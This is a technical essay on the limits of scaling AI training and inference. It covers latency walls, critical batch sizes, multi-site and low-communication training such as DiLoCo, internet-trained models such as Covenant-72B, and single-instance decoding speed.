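| Hardware | Where utilisation falls, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s in nodes of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links between all GPUs as fast as those within a node | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The second improvement has partly arrived, because current racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links instead of eight. The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore looks too low for the newest hardware. In the paper's formula for bandwidth limits, the threshold rises with the square of the number of GPUs in a node, if nothing else changes, so going from 8 to 72 would raise it 81-fold, to more than 10³⁰ FLOP. That estimate is too high, because the full simulation, which includes delays, gives only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP even with fast links everywhere, and newer chips need more data per second to stay busy.

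### The latency wall

More GPUs and more cables can always add bandwidth, but they can't shorten the chain of steps inside an update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication. They allow 9 microseconds in all, to include the messages between GPUs. Each layer in their model has two multiplications in the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and takes the time of two more in the backward pass. With 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the limit follows in five steps:

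1. One update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens per update, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Written as a formula, the largest number of parameters is:

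- *N* = (*b*/*L*) × *t* ÷ (80 × *t*L)

Here *b* is the batch size in tokens, *L* the number of layers, *t* the length of the run and *t*L the time for one multiplication. This is Amdahl's law applied to training, and adding GPUs does not change the result. Latency hardly matters in present runs, because a typical multiplication takes a millisecond or more. Epoch AI still expects latency to be the hardest of these limits to overcome, because it has improved more slowly than any other important property of GPUs since 2017.

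The wall rises with the square of the batch size. Doubling the batch doubles the text that the model can train on in three months, which allows twice as many parameters. Training twice the parameters on twice the text takes four times the computation.

A batch of 4 million tokens is also small by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used batches of up to 63 million. With everything else held fixed, putting that number into the formula raises the wall by a factor of (63 ÷ 4)², or about 250, to more than 5 × 10³³ FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such a model needs text in proportion to all its parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. On that assumption, the wall for a model that uses one in 32 of its experts is 32 times lower, which would leave only about an eightfold gain.

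Fewer layers would help as much as larger batches, since halving the number of layers also moves the wall fourfold. But a shallower model can do fewer dependent steps in one pass, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance it would lose. Developers could also train on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but they would get a weaker model for the same computation.

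### How large batches can get

The limits on training therefore depend a good deal on how fast the critical batch size grows. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Earlier work had tied the critical batch size to the model's error or to total computation. A separate group, Zhang and others, found almost the same growth rate in 2024 with a different training method, which makes the result more credible.

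For a run of 85 billion tokens, their formula gives a critical size of about 12 million tokens. This fits an older experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, in which doubling the batch to 16.8 million tokens gave no further speed-up. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that batches of up to 2 million tokens were below the critical size in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The formula gives a critical size of about 4.5 million tokens for runs of that length.

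The formula gives a critical size of about 130 million when extrapolated to 15 trillion tokens, but the longest run by Bergsma and colleagues used only 549 billion. The critical size may not grow so smoothly within a single run. Tao and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Merrill and others in which it rose and then levelled off.

Bergsma and colleagues also conclude that a developer who wants to finish training quickly may do better with a smaller model and more text, because training on more text allows larger batches. This holds if larger models take longer to update. If a developer could spread a larger model over more GPUs without slowing the updates, a large model trained on less text would finish sooner.

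The optimiser also affects how well a model trains with large batches. Most developers have used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared it with Muon and SOAP, which treat each table of weights as a whole. They tested mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, training stayed stable with Muon and SOAP, while AdamW's results got worse.

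Part of the explanation is that each expert receives only some of the tokens. If a model uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, each expert receives about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The shared parts of the model still process the whole batch, so they are the parts that need an optimiser suited to large batches.

In the run of 3 trillion tokens, the larger batches typically did worse than smaller ones at first and overtook them later, but the benchmark scores were mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained with Muon scored 58.2% with batches of 25 million tokens, 56.8% with 50 million and 55.6% with 75 million. On coding tests, batches of 50 million tokens did best. The runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so it is uncertain whether frontier developers could use such batches as successfully.

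These findings suggest that the 2024 estimates were cautious. When Epoch AI replaced the original assumption about batch growth with the faster rate that Zhang and others had measured, the training compute at which utilisation falls rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Using the even faster rate that DeepSeek had reported, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got 3 × 10³³ FLOP. In their most favourable case, the latency wall is at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Better optimisers could therefore raise the limits more than any of the hardware improvements that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated.

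### How close present runs are

The leading developers publish little about their training, so the size of the largest runs in late 2026 can only be estimated. Epoch AI put the largest known run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and found that such runs were growing four to five times a year. Two more years of that growth would give roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which is one-twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁸ at which utilisation falls in the original estimate, and one twenty-thousandth of the latency wall. At that rate, the 400-fold increase from the 2024 run to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP takes about four years, which points to late 2028, rather than the three or so years that Epoch AI expected.

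Counting chips gives a similar answer. Tao and colleagues measured 858 trillion useful FLOP/s per GPU on NVIDIA's B300, a late version of the Blackwell chip, though on only 512 of them. A cluster of 100,000, about the size Dan Fu described as new in late 2025, would do 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months if it kept up that rate. Doing 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time would take about 3 million B300s. If Rubin GPUs are 3.5 times as fast in practice, 850,000 of them would be enough, and they would fill 21 sites like the 100-megawatt one NVIDIA describes.

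That cluster would be very large but not absurd. Training runs near the higher limits are less realistic. At September 2024 prices, renting H100s for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and a run at the latency wall would be twenty times larger. Developers are likely to run out of money or electricity well before they reach that wall.

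### Why longer runs do not help

A developer short of chips could train for longer on the same cluster. Based on 38 models, Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. But it argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

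The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better methods and better chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that hardware does 1.35 times as much for the same money, so a project that waits a year gets about four times as much out of each dollar. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts a run *t* years before it. A longer run has more time to compute, but with older methods and chips, so its value is proportional to:

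- *t* ÷ 4.05^*t*

This is largest at *t* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. By the same formula, a run of 18 months is worth hardly more than one of three months. Epoch AI's confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithms might improve twofold or sixfold a year. If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, the best run length would get shorter.

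The argument is based on economics rather than physics, and it assumes that a run's chips and methods are fixed from the day it starts. Developers can add new chips during a run, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and could perhaps adopt some new methods. Still, few runs have lasted longer than six months. On the current trend, run lengths would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will have to use more chips at once to sustain the growth in computation.

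Longer training runs also raise the limits on a single cluster. The point at which utilisation falls and the latency wall both scale with the square of the time available, so training for nine months instead of three would raise both ninefold, though a developer can make that gain only once.

### What reinforcement learning changes

These estimates all cover pre-training, in which the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a task, such as a proof or a program. Another program scores them, and the optimiser makes successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. But generation can still take up much of the computation, because it uses the chips less efficiently and developers may discard many attempts.

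The attempts are independent, so a thousand groups of GPUs can work on a thousand attempts without an all-reduce. Each group needs the current weights and sends back text. At 17 bits per token, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes up about 64 kilobytes, whereas the gradients of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes. This part of training can therefore grow well past the point where pre-training would lose utilisation, and its GPUs don't all have to be in the same building.

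However, each update takes far longer. A model that writes 100 tokens per second takes five minutes to write an attempt of 30,000 tokens. If every update waits for such attempts to finish, only about 26,000 updates fit into three months, compared with the 2.2 billion that the latency wall would allow in pre-training. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting the model keep writing with slightly outdated weights while the optimiser works on earlier attempts. The model then learns partly from attempts that its current version might not have made, which can make training less stable if the weights are too old.

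More GPUs can generate more attempts for each update, but extra attempts at the same tasks eventually add little, just as extra tokens do beyond the critical batch size. How soon this happens probably depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. A few dozen attempts provide most of what the optimiser can use if the model succeeds half the time, but if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a few dozen will usually include no success to learn from, and thousands may be worth generating.

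## Training one model across distant sites

Pre-training is harder to spread across several sites than reinforcement learning. The main reason to do it anyway is to get enough electricity. A utility that can supply one gigawatt at a single location may struggle to supply ten there, while many existing power stations have a few hundred megawatts to spare. A developer can lay enough fibre between the sites to exchange gradients after every batch, or change the training method so the sites rarely need to communicate.

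### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates how much data the fibre would have to carry. In its design, a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects data centres near 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Epoch AI doubts that these stations would be available and uses them only to show that the capacity exists. The sites would hold about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days, at 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it considered the largest training run to date.

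The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites divide each batch by data parallelism. The time available for exchanging gradients follows in five steps:

1. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues' results gives a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens.
2. The text therefore makes 1.8 million batches, and each can take about 4.8 seconds.
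3. If the exchange is to add at most 5% to the training time, it has to finish in about 0.24 seconds.
4. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and the switches along the way add less than one.
5. The gradient consists of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.15 petabits (10¹⁵ bits), which takes about 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second.

Each gradient exchange takes a little over 0.21 seconds, which adds about four and a half days to the run. Signal delay accounts for only 12 hours of this, because the sites exchange gradients rarely relative to the time a signal takes to travel between them.

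The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that they would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for the fibre, mostly for digging, and $120 million is for switches. That is a small fraction of the cost of the buildings, at about $90 billion, and the racks, at $150 billion. Even the smallest site would have enough network ports, since its racks could together send about 44 petabits per second.

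The batch size is the most doubtful number in the design, because the longest run by Bergsma and colleagues was about 3,600 times shorter than this one. If the batch could be no larger than DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, each batch would take 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would make the run almost 80% longer. More bandwidth could not bring this below 5%, because the signal delay alone would add 9%. Keeping the signal delay within 5% would require a batch of at least about 110 million tokens, slightly more than the largest that Khona and colleagues tested. These figures assume that the GPUs wait during every exchange. In practice, they can send the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones, which would reduce the wait.

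### What companies have tried

In 2025, NVIDIA tested synchronised training over a long distance with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first used 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, so training across two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. A message and its reply took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for light in fibre over that distance.

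NVIDIA's software does the all-reduce in three stages. The GPUs at each site first add up their gradients so that each one has the site's total for one slice of the model. Each GPU then exchanges only its slice with the other site, and the GPUs at each site share the finished slices among themselves. The long link therefore carries each site's total once, instead of a separate gradient from every GPU. The software also divides the messages into chunks and sends them while the GPUs are computing.

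Because the two sites still synchronized every update, the distance should not have affected the model's quality. But NVIDIA was testing equipment it sells, its results omit the link's bandwidth, and the test used 3,072 GPUs, less than a thousandth of the number in Epoch AI's design.

According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5, a leading model, across several nearby data-centre buildings, probably two to four. Microsoft has described a network for training one model across data centres in different regions. Its Wisconsin site, which is part of this plan, is due to use several gigawatts. Neither example is a frontier training run across thousands of kilometres.

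Epoch AI expects companies to make single sites as large as they can before they connect distant ones. More links mean more possible failures, a fibre route through several states needs many permits, and a future training method might need more communication than distant sites can support. Crusoe says a campus it plans to build in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts.

### Exchanging updates less often

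Synchronised training is impractical without dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years. Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic by letting each site make many updates alone.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One round works like this:

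1. All sites start with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site makes *H* updates on its own text, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from *θ*, and the sites average these differences to get Δ.
4. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update *θ*.
5. Every site starts the next round from the new *θ*.

Suppose a weight is 1.00 at the start of a round, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. The outer optimiser also has momentum, so it adds part of the change from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, it may go below 0.92. The DiLoCo paper reports that an outer optimiser with momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

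The idea comes from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that the basic federated method is the same as ordinary data parallelism if every device makes one update per round. Making more updates per round reduces traffic proportionally. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 updates per round with only a small loss of quality.

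Sites save bandwidth by limiting the information available to each training step. During a round, one site's updates cannot affect another's, so their copies of the model diverge and the average is a compromise between them.

### Making each exchange smaller

Exchanging updates less often is not enough for a large model. Charles, Teston and colleagues simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Conventional training needed links of nearly 690 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo with 100 updates per round still needed 72 gigabits per second, over a thousand times the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example. Researchers have therefore combined DiLoCo with three ways of reducing the network load.

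Plain DiLoCo sends the whole model at the end of each round, so the network is idle for most of the round and then overloaded. A streaming version spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them in turn. With 24 fragments and 24 updates per round, for example, each site sends one fragment after every update. The site keeps training while the fragment is in transit and loads the merged version one or two updates later.

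Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32% and going to 1 bit raised it by 83%.

Sparsification sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends 64 from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, or 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Each site also keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's difference. This record is probably why 2 bits were enough for SparseLoCo, even though 2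 bits ruined the model in Google's test.

Sites can also save time by letting their weights differ slightly instead of making them match exactly. Experiments in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) showed much higher utilisation with this method, and the models learned about as well as under DiLoCo or somewhat worse.

### Sites that do not wait for each other

In ordinary DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. Hardware failures make this a serious problem in very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in fully synchronised training a single failure can stop the whole run.

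Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, trains without waiting for every site. A central program collects fragments from the sites that are ready, waits briefly for late ones, and merges what it has. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. When a site fails, the others keep training, and the failed site later copies the current model from a healthy one.

Google published both real and simulated results, and they support different claims.

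| What Google compared | Decoupled DiLoCo | Conventional training | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real training |
| Speed across distant sites | About the same as in one data centre | More than 10 to 20 times slower | Real training |
| Bandwidth needed for eight data centres | 0.84 gigabits per second | 198 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Useful training with 1.2 million unreliable chips | 88% | 27% | Simulation |

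The speed result comes from a model with 12 billion parameters that Google trained across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Google's technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth for conventional training. The test does show that the method works over existing connections between data centres.

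The benchmark scores come from a different model. The paper's score tables stop at 9 billion parameters, and the 64.4% matches the average for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The scores are good evidence that the method barely affects quality at that size, but they don't measure the cross-country model's performance. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter models gave mixed results. The one trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%).

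The simulated bandwidth also assumes a model with 5 billion parameters, one second per update, 95% utilisation and 4-bit quantisation. Without the quantisation, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second. The 27% is for a conventional system that can't continue without its failed chips. Google already has a version that can continue without them, and it reached 58% in the same simulation, so the fairer comparison is 88% with 58%.

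### What the savings cost

Charles and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of lost quality. They compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text, with 30 updates per round. The table gives the change in the model's error for different numbers of replicas, which are copies of the model that train separately.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
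| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The performance gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training narrows as models grow, and with two replicas DiLoCo does slightly better. One reason may be the outer optimiser, which improved results even with a single replica, where DiLoCo saves no communication. With four replicas, however, the gap did not narrow further as models grew from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters.

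These small percentages matter because reducing a model's error by even 1% takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates from this study that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing training computation by 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of 6.

Charles and colleagues' own formula can serve as a check. With *N* parameters and *M* replicas, it makes the error proportional to:

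- *N*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116

To cancel the effect of more replicas, *N* has to grow in proportion to *M*^0.118. The training text grows in proportion to the model, so computation grows as the square of this, *M*^0.236, which is a factor of 1.6 for eight replicas and nearly 9 for 10,000. But the formula assumes the same percentage gap at every model size, and the measured gap was smaller for larger models. At 2.4 billion parameters, the 1.1% gap for eight replicas corresponds to only about 25% more computation than ordinary training. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight replicas, so any figure for 10,000 is a guess.

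Dedicated fibre is probably the better choice for a company that can afford it. By the same formula, splitting Epoch AI's design into 23 replicas would roughly double the computation needed, on racks worth $150 billion. Even if the true loss were only a few per cent, the lost computation would be worth more than the $410 million network. Low-communication training makes more sense where a company wants to use spare or older chips at sites without such links, or where failures would otherwise stop the run.

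DiLoCo can also finish training sooner, even on a fast network, because its best batch size grows with the number of replicas. The best batch size for eight replicas is about twice that for one, so training on the same text takes about half as many sequential updates.

### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have gone further and trained models on machines with different owners. *Agora* (2026), which presents one such system, lists the conditions that conventional training assumes and the internet does not provide: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

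| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |

The company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1 in 2024, using DiLoCo and 8-bit quantisation on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. Each group trained alone for about 38 minutes and then took 8.3 minutes to exchange updates with the others, so the GPUs were computing 82% of the time.

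Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave the training run for Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. A checking program tested whether a participant's update reduced the model's error on a small sample of text, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The organisers paid rewards through a blockchain, and these tests made it harder to earn them by copying someone else's update.

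Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time. They also say that participants downloaded at no more than 500 megabits per second, which is inconsistent with the reported communication time. At 14 bits for each number sent, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, and the GPUs would have been computing less than two-thirds of the time. The reported time would fit a limit of 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and well beyond most home connections.

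The model's quality is easier to confirm because Lidin and colleagues published the model. Covenant-72B scored slightly above the 65.6% that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B achieved on MMLU, but below LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of common sense. Meta trained LLaMA-2 in its own data centres on almost twice as much text, but that model dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text. The result shows that training over the internet can produce a sound model of this size, but not that it matches current data-centre methods.

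Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold a complete copy of the model, so the organisers expected each to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which rules out ordinary home computers. Protocol Models, from Pluralis Research, instead uses pipeline parallelism, so each machine holds only some of the layers. It restricts the intermediate results that machines exchange to a small range of possible values, which compresses them up to a hundredfold. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

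Reinforcement learning is better suited to the internet because the model's attempts are independent of each other. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The nodes that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that trained on them. In such systems, the attempts often come from weights that are two to five updates old.

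### Chips may run out before bandwidth

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than training the largest frontier models. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

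Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap with frontier training runs. Its training used less than twice as much computation as Consilience's, and about 1/2,000 of the 10²⁷ FLOP that a frontier run in late 2026 would use if recent growth continues.

Limited bandwidth is unlikely to be why Covenant-72B's training run was so small. The run had 20 participants at a time with eight GPUs each, or around 160 GPUs, and by its own figures it averaged about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts a leading data centre at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 4,000 times as much. Better compression would have let the 160 GPUs spend a little more time computing, but only more hardware could have closed that gap.

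Epoch AI used two earlier projects to judge how much hardware a decentralised network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, a network could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as the leading models of 2023 and 2024 needed. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a gigawatt of AI hardware, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These machines can't train models, so the comparison only shows how much people have been willing to invest in a decentralised network when it paid them.

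Training over the internet could in principle draw on far more chips than any one site holds. Epoch AI counted AI hardware equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide in late 2025, with less than 2% of it at the largest site. But most of these chips belong to companies that have their own uses for them, and a frontier developer gets more from a chip in its own data centre than from one connected over the internet. Epoch AI therefore expects such training to keep growing for another three to six years but not to reach the frontier this decade.

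## Running one model fast and running many copies

Once a model is trained, a company can load the same weights onto many groups of GPUs and run separate instances on each group. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, the text it is currently working from. Unlike chips training a model together, instances don't exchange gradients, so a company with more chips can run more instances. But each instance still writes its answer one token at a time, so extra chips increase the number of answers much more than the speed of each one.

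### The speed limit on one instance

To produce a token, the chips have to read every weight the model uses for it, and they can't start on the next token until this one is finished. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, about the bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU, reading them takes 12.5 milliseconds. The model can then write at most 80 tokens per second.

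If the weights are spread over the 72 GPUs of a rack, each GPU reads only its own share, which takes 0.17 milliseconds. But the GPUs must then combine their partial results several times in each layer. If a token takes 200 such exchanges of 10 microseconds each, they add 2 milliseconds, and the model writes about 460 tokens per second. Rubin GPUs, with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, would raise this only to about 480 tokens per second, and even infinitely fast memory could not raise it above 500.

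That ceiling comes from engineering rather than physics. Light crosses two metres of fibre in about 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time allowed for each exchange. Most of the delay is in the electronics and software. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that NVIDIA's communication software takes about 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange, however close together the GPUs are.

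Erdil's paper calculates how fast a given model can run on given chips. For short texts and one user, a simplified version of the calculation is:

- time per token = 8*Lt*(√*N* − 1) + *W* ÷ (*N* × *B*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *t* the time a message takes to travel between neighbouring GPUs (about a microsecond), *N* the number of GPUs, *W* the size of the weights and *B* the memory bandwidth of one GPU. Adding GPUs shortens the time spent reading the weights, *W* ÷ (*N* × *B*), but lengthens the exchanges, because more GPUs take part in each one.

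Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, runs fastest on 26 H100s by this formula. The exchanges take 2.6 milliseconds per token and the reading takes 1.6, which gives 234 tokens per second. On 104 H100s, the reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges take 5.9, and the speed falls to 159 tokens per second. So even if cost doesn't matter, adding GPUs to one instance eventually slows it down.

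At that best number, shorter delays help more than faster memory. For a large model, making memory eight times as fast would halve the time per token, but cutting delays to an eighth would reduce it to a quarter. This helps explain why single answers have sped up so little. Erdil's fuller calculation gives Llama 3 70B a top speed of 105 tokens per second on the V100 and 152 on the H100, although the H100 can do about ten times as much arithmetic per second.

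Measurements broadly support the calculation. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B at about 400. Erdil expects the time per token to grow roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's tests of its PaLM models fit this closely, with 4 milliseconds per token for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion.

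### Drafting ahead and on-chip memory

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through a large model. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model then processes the whole draft at once, just as it would process text from a user. It keeps each drafted token with probability:

- min(1, *p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the large model gives the token and *q* is the probability that the small model gave it. A token always stays if the large model rates it at least as likely as the small one did, and stays half the time if the large model rates it half as likely. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from an adjusted set of probabilities. The finished text has exactly the same statistics as text the large model writes alone.

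Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for typical pairs of models. At 80%, a draft of five tokens yields about 3.4 tokens on average. If the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1, a round takes 15 milliseconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds per token instead of 10. Each extra drafted token adds less than the one before, and at 80% acceptance a pass yields at most five tokens on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil estimates that the method doubles the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost.

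Another approach is to keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, as Groq's chips do. This avoids most of the reading time, but each chip holds very little, so a model has to be spread over many of them. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of on-chip cache, so storing 100 gigabytes that way would take 2,000 chips. In the 72-GPU rack example, reading took only 0.17 of the 2.17 milliseconds per token, so on-chip memory would help very little there unless the exchanges also became faster.

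Ordinary GPUs can use their caches in a similar way. One layer of Llama 2 70B takes 1.75 gigabytes, which fits in the combined caches of 35 H100s. A larger group could therefore load the next layer's weights while waiting for an exchange to finish. Designers can also remove some exchanges. In a standard transformer layer, one block gathers information from other tokens and a second block processes the result. PaLM runs both blocks in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges, though it also removes a dependent step from each layer.

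### Speed for one user and total throughput

Serving many users in one batch raises throughput, but each user gets a slower answer than they could alone. The table compares the fastest possible settings in Erdil's calculation with economical ones, which he chose to fit how much customers seem to pay for speed. All the settings use H100s and speculative decoding.

| Model and setting | Tokens per second for each user | Users at once | GPUs | Total tokens per second per GPU |
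|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, fastest | 189 | 1 | 24 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B, economical | 107 | 136 | 7 | 2,080 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, fastest | 122 | 1 | 48 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, economical | 61 | 58 | 8 | 440 |
| DeepSeek-V3, fastest | 215 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3, economical | 116 | 247 | 54 | 530 |

With H100s at $2 an hour, a million tokens from Llama 3 70B cost about $0.27 at the economical setting. The fastest setting is less than twice as fast and costs about $70, or 260 times as much.

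Total throughput has no such ceiling. Each additional group of seven GPUs lets the provider serve another 136 users at 107 tokens per second, and the groups do not need to communicate once each has received its requests. But adding groups does not speed up any single user's response, so a 100,000-token chain of reasoning still takes over 15 minutes.

Long contexts reduce both speed and throughput. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in its context and reads them again for each new one. By Erdil's formula, Llama 3 70B stores about 330 kilobytes per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 33 gigabytes, almost half the size of the model's weights at 8 bits each. Users in a batch share the weights but not these stored results, so the chips have to read a separate set for every user.

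### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to put many instances on one problem is to let each of them try it alone and then pick one answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts will include a right answer 63% of the time, and 500 attempts will include one 99.3% of the time. The attempts can all run at once, so 500 take hardly longer than one. In practice they are not fully independent, because every instance has the same weights and tends to make the same mistakes. If the model can't solve a problem at all, more attempts won't help.

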